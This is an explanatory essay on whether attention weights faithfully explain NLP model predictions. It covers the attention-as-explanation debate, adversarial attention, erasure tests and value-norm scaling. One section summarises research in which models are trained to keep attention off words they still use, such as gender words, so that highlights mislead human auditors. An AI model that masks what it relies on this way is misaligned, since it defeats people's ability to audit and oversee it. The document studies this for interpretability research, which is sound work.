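# Attention weights as explanations: value-norm scaling and head selection compared with raw attention

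## What are attention weights, and what would make them an explanation?

In neural text models, attention updates the vector representing one piece of text by mixing in vectors from other pieces. Attention weights are the proportions of the mix. Each weight is non-negative, and the weights for any one update add up to 1, so they look like shares of credit divided among the input words. If a model labels a film review negative and its largest attention weights are on "dull", a reader might conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the word caused the label.

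That reading is at least as old as the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the architecture in *Attention Is All You Need* and mentioned as a side benefit that attention might make models more interpretable. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether the weights explain predictions at all, but Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025) still used attention as one of three methods for measuring how much each input token contributes to a generated text.

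Quality estimation is the task of predicting how good a translation is without a reference translation to compare it with. Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2021), in *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task*, built models that read a source sentence together with its machine translation and return one score for the pair. One of these models serves here as an example of what attention weights could and could not explain. It uses XLM-RoBERTa Large, a multilingual Transformer that Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) presented in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* and trained on text in 100 languages.

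### One attention head, step by step

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. XLM-RoBERTa Large turns each token into a vector of 1,024 numbers and then updates these vectors repeatedly. The quality estimation model takes the source and the translation as one sequence, so the vector for a word in either text can include information from the other.

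An attention head is a single attention computation with its own learned matrices. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write out its steps, and the account here follows theirs. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the vectors of the $n$ tokens, and let token $i$ be the one that the head is updating. The head multiplies $x_i$ by one matrix to get a query, and multiplies every token's vector by two other matrices to get a key and a value vector:

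$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W^K, \qquad v_j = x_j W^V$$

(Some implementations also add a learned constant to each.) The query and the keys serve only to set the weights. The head takes the dot product of $q_i$ with each key $k_j$, which measures how well the two match, and divides it by $\sqrt{d'}$, where $d'$ is the number of dimensions in a key. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that very large dot products would leave the next step with gradients too small to learn from. That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

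$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d'})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d'})}$$

The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $j$ gets when the head updates token $i$. Researchers usually say that token $i$ "attends to" token $j$. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A weight of 0.67 therefore shows that one token matched the query better than the others, but not whether any of them matched well.

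The head then adds up the value vectors in these proportions and multiplies the sum by a last matrix, the output projection, which maps the result back into the model's main representation:

$$y_i = \Big( \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} v_j \Big) W^O$$

The weight is only one of two factors in each term of that sum. A token with a large weight but a very short value vector adds almost nothing. Value-norm scaling therefore multiplies each weight by the length of the corresponding value vector.

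### Heads and layers

A Transformer runs several attention heads in parallel in each layer. XLM-RoBERTa Large has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads in total, and each head works in a smaller space of 64 dimensions (1,024 divided by 16). Each layer joins its heads' outputs, applies the output projection, and adds the result to its input vectors. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately, and the layer adds the network's output to the network's input. The result goes to the next layer.

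Each head produces its own matrix of weights for each sentence pair, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token that receives attention. A 40-token pair yields 1,600 weights in a single head and 614,400 in the whole model. So it is a little misleading to speak of *the* attention of such a model, as if it had only one set of weights.

The heads also differ in what they pick out, so a weight that is informative in one head may mean little in another. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined the 144 heads of BERT, an earlier English Transformer. In one head, a direct object's highest attention weight was on its verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best rule that always guesses a word at a fixed distance. Across all grammatical relations together, though, the best single head reached only 34.5%, compared with 26.3%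 for the fixed-distance rule.

Attention weights are also harder to interpret in deeper layers. In the first layer, the vector at a word's position holds only that word and its place in the sequence. By the eighteenth, seventeen layers have mixed in information from other positions. A central objection in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) is that attention weights show how strongly the model draws on each *representation* at one point in the computation, and that representation may already contain information from other words. A high weight at the position of "bank" in an upper layer can therefore reflect those other words rather than "bank" itself.

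### From a matrix to one score per word

An explanation of the kind at issue here gives each word a single score, and a head gives a square matrix. Treviso and colleagues bridge the gap by averaging each column over all the attending tokens:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}$$

Each row of the matrix sums to 1, so the averaged scores also sum to 1. Here is an invented head on a three-token input, where the tokenizer has split "kitten" into two pieces.

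| Attending token | weight on "the" | weight on "kit" | weight on "ten" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "kit" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| "ten" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last step is to combine the scores of word pieces into word scores, because people judge words but the model processes pieces. Suppose "kitten" is split into two pieces that score 0.3 each, and "the" scores 0.4. "Kitten" ranks above "the" if the pieces are summed, but below it if we take their mean or maximum, so this choice can reverse a ranking without any change in the model. Treviso and colleagues tried all three on their task and found that the sum worked best overall. Clark and colleagues had also summed the attention *to* a word's pieces, but they averaged the attention *from* them, which keeps each word's outgoing weights at a total of 1.

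The sum gives rare and long words an advantage because tokenizers tend to cut them into more pieces. This advantage doesn't depend on how strongly the head weighted any one piece. The averaging also loses information because it counts every attending token equally, whether or not that token's update made any difference later on.

The XLM-RoBERTa model produces 384 candidate explanations for each prediction, one per attention head. To get a single explanation, you have to average them or choose one.

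### What an explanation should get right

An explainer is any procedure that scores each input word for its importance to a model's output. Averaged attention meets this definition, but so would randomly generated scores, so meeting it doesn't show that an explanation is accurate. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) separates local explanations, which concern one decision, from global ones, which concern the model's overall behaviour. The finding about direct objects in BERT is global. The dispute over attention and the translation case mostly concern local explanations.

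Plausibility and faithfulness are different goals for a local explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. For word scores, plausibility can be measured by how well the scores agree with the words that people mark as the reason. Faithfulness depends on what the model used to reach its output, not on which words people mark.

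An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. The content words look like reasons and the punctuation marks don't, so users learn when to trust the model and perform better at their task. But none of the highlights has any connection with how the model reached its output.

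The same can happen in translation. Suppose a quality estimation model has learned to give long sentences low scores, and an explainer highlights a mistranslated verb in a long sentence. A translator would find the explanation excellent, even though the verb did not affect the score. A faithful explanation would attribute the low score to every word, since each adds to the length, but it would not help the translator locate the error. Which explanation is better depends on whether one wants to repair the translation or understand the model.

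Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. A list of word scores compresses a very large computation, so it will be wrong about some inputs. A single counterexample is therefore a poor reason to discard a method. They suggest asking instead whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

Averaged attention can be usefully faithful only if three conditions hold. The weights must track how much each token adds to the head's output, the vector at each position must still mainly represent the word there, and the head's output must matter to the final score. The formulas guarantee none of these. The model computes its attention weights before the output and without reference to it. If we added a second scoring layer to the same Transformer and trained only that layer to predict fluency, a text's averaged weights would be the same "explanation"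 for its fluency score as for its quality score. Attention weights are also non-negative, so they can't show whether a word raised or lowered a score.

### The rival explainers

Other explainers start from the output, and attention has to compete with them.

**Gradient × input** scores a word by taking the dot product of its input vector and the gradient of the output with respect to that vector. The gradient measures how much the output would respond to a small change in the vector. The method needs one forward and one backward pass through the model, and its scores can be negative.

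**Integrated gradients** repairs a blind spot in that method. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though it is responsible for the whole output. Their method instead follows a straight line from an uninformative baseline $x'$, such as a vector of zeros, to the actual input $x$, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

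$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, dt$$

In the example, this gives the input a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. But the baseline is still a choice, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that the choices of baseline and path determine which features the method highlights.

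**Leave-one-out** removes one word at a time, or replaces it with a mask token, and measures how much the output changes. The altered sentence may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is unusual rather than because the missing word was important.

**LIME** makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple surrogate model to the outputs. The surrogate's coefficients are the word scores.

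Unlike all of these, **rationalizers** change the model itself. One component selects words from the input, and a second must make the prediction from those words alone. Bastings and Filippova say that such models can guarantee faithful explanations but may be open to "trojans". The risk is that the selecting component, which has read the whole text, can use its choice of words to pass on information that the words themselves do not contain.

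Bastings and Filippova think attention compares poorly with the gradient and leave-one-out methods. They argue that a developer who wants to know which input words mattered to a prediction can use methods designed for that purpose, which cover the whole path from input to output, and that it is a coincidence that attention supplies one number per token. This is a strong argument about faithfulness, though they acknowledge that a method can cover the whole path and still give unreliable scores. It doesn't apply to someone who wants highlights that match the errors a translator would mark.

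## Do experiments show that attention weights fail to explain predictions?

Experiments show that attention weights are an unreliable guide to which words a prediction depended on, but not that the weights are arbitrary. Most of the experiments used recurrent networks with a single attention layer, which are much simpler than a transformer with hundreds of heads, so the results apply only partly to translation quality estimation.

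Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute in *Attention is not Explanation* with tests on text classification, question answering and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another). The texts included film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, so the vector at each position also holds information about neighbouring words. A single attention layer gives each position one weight, and the model predicts from the weighted sum of the vectors. With no heads to choose between and no later layers to complicate interpretation, this is in that respect an easier case for attention than a transformer.

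### Agreement with other explainers

If attention weights identify the important words, they should rank words roughly as other explanation methods do. Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ to compare attention rankings with those from gradients and leave-one-out. This statistic is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

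| Texts | Gradients, LSTM | Gradients, words encoded separately | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, negative | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Newsgroup posts about baseball | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Discharge summaries, diabetes | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Artificial questions needing two facts | −0.02 | 0.68 | −0.01 |

A τ of 0.44 means that attention and gradients order about 72% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. No LSTM result in the study averaged above 0.49. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by roughly 0.2 to 0.25 in τ.

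The most informative results are in the middle column, where Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately. Attention then agreed with gradients fairly well on every dataset, so much of the disagreement seems to come from the LSTM mixing information between words before the attention layer.

In the best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found these correlations convincing and did not re-examine them. Other researchers have objected to the test itself. Jain and Wallace had already said they did not regard gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and without a ground truth, a low correlation shows only that two rankings differ, not which one is wrong. Both may be right about different things, since deleting a word is not the same as shifting its vector slightly.

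*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Their follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), compared two attention-based explanations with five more recent explainers on two kinds of task. Attention did not correlate strongly with any of the five. But on the transformer, none of the explainers correlated strongly with any other. Every method would fail this test, including whichever one we used as the reference, so the low correlations are poor evidence against attention in particular.

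### Different weights, same prediction

In the second experiment in *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace tested whether a prediction would have changed if the model had attended to other words. They froze the vectors at each position, shuffled the attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Many predictions barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the weight.

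They then searched, for each text, for weights as far as possible from the originals. They measured the distance between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and cannot exceed about 0.69. The search was allowed to change the output by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. Even within these limits, it often found weights close to the maximum distance. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", and the search found weights that highlighted "was" and left the output at 0.01. The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few terms in the summary were decisive.

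Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the attention layer computes a model's attention weights from the text, using parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace substituted new weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any one model could produce them. Their search could also try many combinations of weights, because the average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and therefore 179 weights that feed into a single output number.

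*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this objection more precise by defining faithfulness with two conditions. An explanation's scores must predict the effects of interventions on the model, and the model must have been trained on, or explicitly regularized for, the altered states those interventions create. Shuffled weights fail the second condition. Leave-one-out also fails it on a model that wasn't trained on inputs with tokens removed, so anyone who dismisses the shuffling experiment on these grounds should be equally wary of leave-one-out.

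Wiegreffe and Pinter then built a fairer version of the search. They trained a whole new model, the adversary, to copy the original model's outputs while keeping its attention as different as possible. For each text its loss was

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

where $\hat{y}_a$ and $\hat{y}_b$ are the outputs of the adversary and the original model, and $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ are their attention weights. The total variation distance (TVD) is, for a yes-or-no classifier, simply the difference between the two predicted probabilities. The KL divergence measures how far apart the weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts.

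Wiegreffe and Pinter found such models for all four datasets they tried. On long film reviews, one adversary scored an F1 of 0.906 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.902 for the original. Its outputs differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average, while its weights diverged by 0.405. As they acknowledge, the objection about pasted-in weights was correct, but the conclusion it was meant to refute still partly held. They add that the text-by-text search had made the weights seem considerably easier to manipulate than they are. On the diabetes data, forcing the weights nearly as far as possible from the original's cut F1 from 0.775 to about 0.64.

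A further control retrained the models with attention weights frozen at equal values. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on newsgroup posts. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets because attention contributed so little. F1 fell more on long film reviews (0.902 to 0.879) and diabetes data (0.775 to 0.706). It's unsurprising that shuffled weights do nearly as well as learned ones on datasets where equal weights also do.

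The other control trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points. On short film reviews the copies had similar attention weights. For patients without diabetes, they varied so much that the large distances in Jain and Wallace's search look unremarkable. I think this control cuts both ways. It makes the adversarial weights less impressive, but it also means that a heatmap for such a patient may tell us more about one training run than about the patient's record. (Separately trained models may of course have different reasons for the same answer, in which case their explanations should differ.)

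### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

The swapping experiments rest on a philosophical premise. Jain and Wallace argue that if attending to other words would have given the same output, one cannot conclude that the model made its prediction because it attended to the words it did. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention offers one possible explanation among several, and that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

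Whether this reply works depends on why the second set of weights gives the same output. Suppose a review calls a film both "dull" and "tedious", and either word is enough for a negative verdict. Weights of 0.8 and 0.1 on the two words can then give the same output as 0.1 and 0.8. Each heatmap points to a sufficient reason, so it does no harm that the weights aren't unique. Jain and Wallace would say the model should highlight both words. That seems right for anyone who wants to know what would have to change for the verdict to change, but one word is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the model had a sensible reason.

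Now suppose instead that the LSTM has spread the same information over the whole review, so that the vectors at all positions are nearly alike. Any weights at all will then give nearly the same sum, and no heatmap explains anything. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Mohankumar and colleagues that found exactly this kind of similarity between LSTM vectors. The swap from "waste" to "was" looks much more like this case than like a swap between two good reasons. The search for alternative weights cannot tell the two cases apart, so by itself it settles less than either side of the dispute suggests. (In a transformer, different weights can also give identical outputs for purely algebraic reasons.)

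Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that for the stricter kind of explanation, which aims to show how a model gets from inputs to outputs, it matters that the model can produce very different weights for the same prediction. The defence that attention is "an explanation" is a defence of plausible explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses it to justify attention over the sentences of a legal case.

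### Do the weights carry any information?

The best evidence in favour of attention is a fourth test by Wiegreffe and Pinter. They took a small network that processes each word without context and forced it to combine the words using weights from outside the network, including an LSTM's attention weights. If the LSTM's weights are arbitrary, they should not help the small network. The table gives the small network's F1.

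| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Copied from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Copied from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, the small network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. It mostly performed poorly with the adversary's weights, often worse than with equal weights. Anemia was the exception, and there the adversary's weights had stayed closer to the original's. On long film reviews, the adversary scored 0.905, but the small network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights. The two sets of weights were therefore not interchangeable, even though the models they came from made nearly the same predictions.

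This refutes the idea that trained attention is noise, but it is weaker evidence that attention is faithful. The small network benefits if the weights fall on words that are useful for the task, which could happen even if the LSTM had relied on something else. Wiegreffe and Pinter say the weights encode a measure of importance that doesn't depend on the model. That description is fair, but it also points to a limitation, because a faithful explanation must identify what this particular model used.

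### Erasing what the model attends to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this more directly. They deliberately used a lenient standard, asking only whether a weight reflects how much the vector at its position matters to the decision, not whether that vector still represents the word there. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 again, and reran the last part of the model. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted the star ratings of reviews.

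Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, but it rarely changed the decision. In models that attended to sentences, typically ten or fewer per document, it changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of documents. On the topic data, it did so in 9.2% of documents, compared with 1.8% for a random sentence. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences.

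Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. Often neither ranking was much use, because a model that attended to hundreds of words could lose a large fraction of them before its decision changed.

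The result depended heavily on how far the encoder mixed information between positions. Decisions changed sooner when each vector could draw only on close neighbours than when a GRU, a close relative of the LSTM, had read the whole text. With no encoder, they changed sooner still, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients or better. This fits the correlation table above, and I think it is the most useful finding in the dispute because it shows that attention weights are decent evidence about words when each vector still represents its own word.

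The statute-prediction study uses a simpler form of the same check, removing the sentences with the most attention to test whether the prediction changes. A change suggests that those sentences matter, but not that they matter most. In Serrano and Smith's experiments, removing the top-weighted items also had a larger effect than removing random ones, yet removing items in order of their gradients changed the decision with fewer removals.

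### Training a model to hide what it uses

All of these experiments took ordinary attention and asked how good it was. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked how bad it could get if a developer wanted to mislead. They chose words that a model was not supposed to use, and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log(1 - \alpha^T m)$$

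Here $m$ is 1 for each forbidden word and 0 for every other word, so $\alpha^T m$ is the total attention on forbidden words. The penalty is zero when that total is 0 and grows without limit as it approaches 1. The model learns to produce these weights itself, so the objection about pasted-in weights doesn't apply.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested models that read a short biography and decided whether the person was a physician or a surgeon, using data skewed so that gender was a useful clue. An LSTM placed half of its attention on gender words such as "she" and "Mr" and reached 96.4% accuracy, compared with 93.3% when those words were removed from the data. With the penalty on attention to gender words, that attention fell to 0.08% and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. For BERT, the penalty applied to whichever head gave the gender words the most attention. That maximum fell from 99.7% to below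 0.001%, while accuracy only fell from 97.2% to 97.1%. BERT reached only 95.0% without gender words in the data, so the penalized model was evidently still using them.

The manipulation did not always preserve performance. In a sentiment task where the forbidden words were the review itself, the LSTM's accuracy dropped from 76.9% to about 61%, although BERT again lost almost nothing. English-to-German translation was also harder to manipulate. Reducing attention to the correct source words from 20.6% to 7.0% lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, by 0.7 points. Reducing it to 1.1% lowered BLEU by 3.8 points from a baseline of 24.4.

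The models used words with tiny attention weights in at least two ways. The LSTM moved information from those words to neighbouring positions before attention was applied. In a task where the pronouns revealed the answer, the penalized LSTM still got over 99% right when Pruthi and colleagues set its attention to the pronouns to zero. A simpler model, which could not move information between words, fell to about 50% in the same test, so it must have been using the pronouns through their tiny weights. It made up for those weights by lengthening the pronouns' vectors, which the weights alone don't show but value-norm scaling could in principle detect.

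Pruthi and colleagues also showed the occupation predictions to three graduate students, with words highlighted according to attention. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the highlights came from ordinary attention and 0% when they came from manipulated attention, though the model relied on gender just as much. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00). Highlights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary scored 1.00, because the weights tended to concentrate on a single uninformative word. The sample was tiny, but the students agreed almost perfectly with one another.

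Pruthi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary attention gives some insight. The penalty has to be added on purpose, which developers with no wish to deceive have no reason to do, and nobody trains a quality estimation model to hide mistranslations. But the experiment does rule out inferring from a low weight that a model ignored a word, which is the inference an auditor looking for bias would want to make.

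### How much carries over to transformers?

Bastings and Filippova point out that the debate has mostly been about LSTM classifiers, where attention may not matter much. They cite Vashishth and colleagues, who found that random weights barely affect text classification, but equal weights badly damage a translation system. Bibal and colleagues describe that work as showing that attention over a single text acts more like a gate than a way of relating one thing to another. This is a point in favour of attention in quality estimation, where the model must compare a source sentence with its translation.

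I wouldn't rely on it too heavily. Jain and Wallace also tested tasks with two texts, and the correlations between attention and gradients were no better there (0.31 to 0.33 for natural language inference). Even in translation, where attention seems best suited, Bastings and Filippova report a finding by Ding and colleagues that saliency methods, which include gradients, match words with their translations better than attention does. Bastings and Filippova ran no experiments of their own, but they point out that computing a gradient takes about one line of code, so convenience is a poor reason to settle for attention.

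In transformers, low weights also can't show that a head is irrelevant, because each head's weights add up to 1 even when nothing later uses its output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of experiments that switch heads off, reports that the heads with the highest attention weights were not necessarily the ones that mattered most to performance. It concludes that examining attention without intervening on the model cannot establish what caused an output.

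*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model's responses to instructions not to use a certain word, which the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes didn't. In the cases where most failures occurred, attention to the forbidden word within the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 either way. These average weights therefore did not help predict whether the model would obey. However, averaging over all heads could easily hide differences in a few informative ones.

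Some researchers have tried to repair attention rather than abandon it. Attention rollout, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists as one of two standard methods for transformers, deals with mixing across layers. It averages each layer's attention matrix $A^{(\ell)}$ with the identity matrix, to allow for the part of each vector that the layer passes on unchanged, and multiplies the results together:

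$$\tilde{A}^L = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{A^{(\ell)} + I}{2}$$

This traces weight back to the input positions but still leaves out the length of the vectors and the final output. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) instead feeds attention weights into Shapley values, which divide credit among inputs according to what each adds to different combinations of the others. Most participants in the debate could probably accept its premise by now, that attention weights carry explanatory information but do not directly determine what each token contributes.

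### Which claims are still standing?

The evidence is strongest against the claim that an attention heatmap can serve, without further testing, as a list of the words that caused a prediction. In recurrent models, this claim fails even the easy version of Serrano and Smith's test. There is less direct evidence for transformers, but Pruthi and colleagues' BERT results show that a model can predict accurately even when its attention weights misrepresent which words it relied on. The experiments also contradict the opposite claim, that trained attention weights are interchangeable with any others that give the same output. Weights from an LSTM were useful to a network with no access to context, while the adversary's weights mostly were not.

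"Attention is not explanation" remains a valid warning about faithfulness, but its two original arguments need qualifying. The weak correlations between attention weights and gradients have been upheld as a finding, but they are now a much weaker criticism of attention. The existence of alternative weights has been confirmed in a fairer test, but it counts against attention only when the alternatives don't point to equally good reasons. It is still an open question whether carefully chosen heads in a transformer are faithful enough for a particular purpose. Bibal and colleagues found few studies that treated attention as an explanation in models with many heads, and most of those concerned grammar rather than single decisions.

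These experiments provide almost no evidence about plausibility, because only the three graduate students were asked which words they thought mattered. Jain and Wallace mention earlier work in which attention weights correlated with human judgements of importance, and the correlation was relatively strong where people agreed with one another. Translation errors might be such a case, since two translators can often agree that a word is mistranslated.

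## Why multiply attention weights by the norms of value vectors?

A head's output depends on both its attention weights and its value vectors, but most experiments in the dispute over attention tested only the weights. Multiplying each weight by the norm (length) of its value vector includes the second factor with little extra computation.

### Splitting a head's output into contributions

Kobayashi and colleagues derive the correction by rearranging the formula for a head's output. Matrix multiplication is linear, so applying the output projection $W^O$ to each value vector before adding them up gives the same result:

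$$y_i = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W^O = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = v_j W^O$$

Each attended token contributes one vector, $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, and the output is the sum of these vectors. Attention weights are never negative, so the length of a contribution is the weight times the length of the transformed vector:

$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{ij} \, \|f(x_j)\|$$

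Kobayashi and colleagues use this product to measure how much token $j$ contributes when the head updates token $i$. Splitting the head's output into per-token contributions is exact, but treating longer contribution vectors as more important is an assumption that can fail when vectors cancel each other out. Value-norm scaling, the version that Treviso and colleagues apply to translations, uses $\alpha_{ij}\|v_j\|$ and so omits the output projection.

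A value vector has the same length whichever token is attending to it. If $a_j$ is a token's attention weight averaged over all the attending tokens, its scaled score is therefore just

$$s_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} \|v_j\| = a_j \|v_j\|$$

Once the model has run, scaling an explanation takes one extra multiplication per token in each head.

The norms also limit how much a head can do. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on language models that generate text by diffusion, uses the triangle inequality to show that a head's summed value vector can't be longer than the sum of its scaled weights:

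$$\Big\| \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} v_j \Big\| \le \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} \|v_j\|$$

Raw attention weights make it easy to overrate a short value vector with a large weight. Suppose a head puts 95% of its weight on a vector of length 0.4 and the rest on vectors no longer than 3. The length of the weighted sum is then at most 0.53. It is just as easy to overlook a long vector with a small weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which contributes 2.0. That is twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

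### An example with five tokens

Suppose a head assigns these averaged weights to five tokens in a translated sentence about a war. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Attention weight | Norm of value vector | Weight × norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "troops" | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| "pursuing" | 0.18 | 3.5 | 0.63 |
| "Austria" | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |
| "withdrawal" | 0.12 | 6 | 0.72 |
| full stop | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

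Raw attention ranks the full stop first, with twice the weight of any word. After scaling, the full stop comes last and "withdrawal" moves from fourth place to first. If "withdrawal" were a mistranslation, a translator would find the scaled explanation much more useful. The scaled scores add up to 2.31 rather than 1, but dividing each by the total would turn them back into shares without changing the ranking.

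The five norms in the table are more spread out than is typical. Their coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 0.62. In BERT-base, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the coefficient for $\|f(x)\|$ averaged 0.22 over the 144 heads, so a typical norm was between 0.78 and 1.22 times its head's mean. They used 992 Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues had released, each consisting of two consecutive paragraphs and averaging 122 tokens.

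If two tokens' value vectors have those norms, the token with the longer vector ranks above the other after scaling only if its attention weight is at least 64% as large. In a typical head, scaling therefore mostly reorders tokens whose weights were already fairly close. Bigger changes require extreme norms, which do occur. The longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest in the head with the most variation, and more than four times as long even in the head with the least.

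Most of the variation in value-vector norms comes from the head's learned transformation rather than from the vectors it receives. The coefficient of variation for the input vectors' norms averaged only 0.12, probably because the previous layer ends by normalizing them. A token can therefore have a long value vector in one head and a short one in another, so the norms have to come from the same head as the attention weights.

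Kobayashi and colleagues point out that ordinary gradients can also leave out the input's magnitude. If an output is $b = ka$, its gradient with respect to $a$ is $k$, however large $a$ is. Gradient × input includes the magnitude by multiplying the gradient by $a$. Value-norm scaling similarly multiplies each attention weight by the norm of its value vector.

Brunner and colleagues had already proposed a different correction, "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. When the input has more tokens than the head has dimensions, some changes to the weights leave the weighted sum unchanged. But a 40-token translation pair has fewer tokens than the 64 dimensions of a head in XLM-RoBERTa Large, so there would usually be nothing to remove, whereas scaling by norms can make a difference at any length.

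### Why BERT attends so much to a separator

The best case for using norms comes from the attention BERT gives to tokens that aren't words. A special separator token, SEP, follows each of the two paragraphs in BERT's input. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to SEP. It occurs twice in a sequence of up to 128 tokens, so it would get about 1/64 of the attention if the attention were spread evenly. If attention weights measured importance, the separator would matter more in these layers than all the words combined.

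Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator token, SEP, is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. A head needs some way of doing this because the softmax makes its weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. Specialized heads attended to SEP when their specialty didn't apply. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attended to SEP. Clark and colleagues doubted that SEP was instead collecting a summary of each paragraph for other heads to read, because when heads updated SEP itself, more than 90% of their attention went to the two SEP tokens, leaving little for the paragraph.

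They tested the idea with gradients. From layer 5 onwards, the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to the attention on SEP was very small, so small changes in that attention would hardly have affected the output. This doesn't explain how half of a head's weight can have so little effect.

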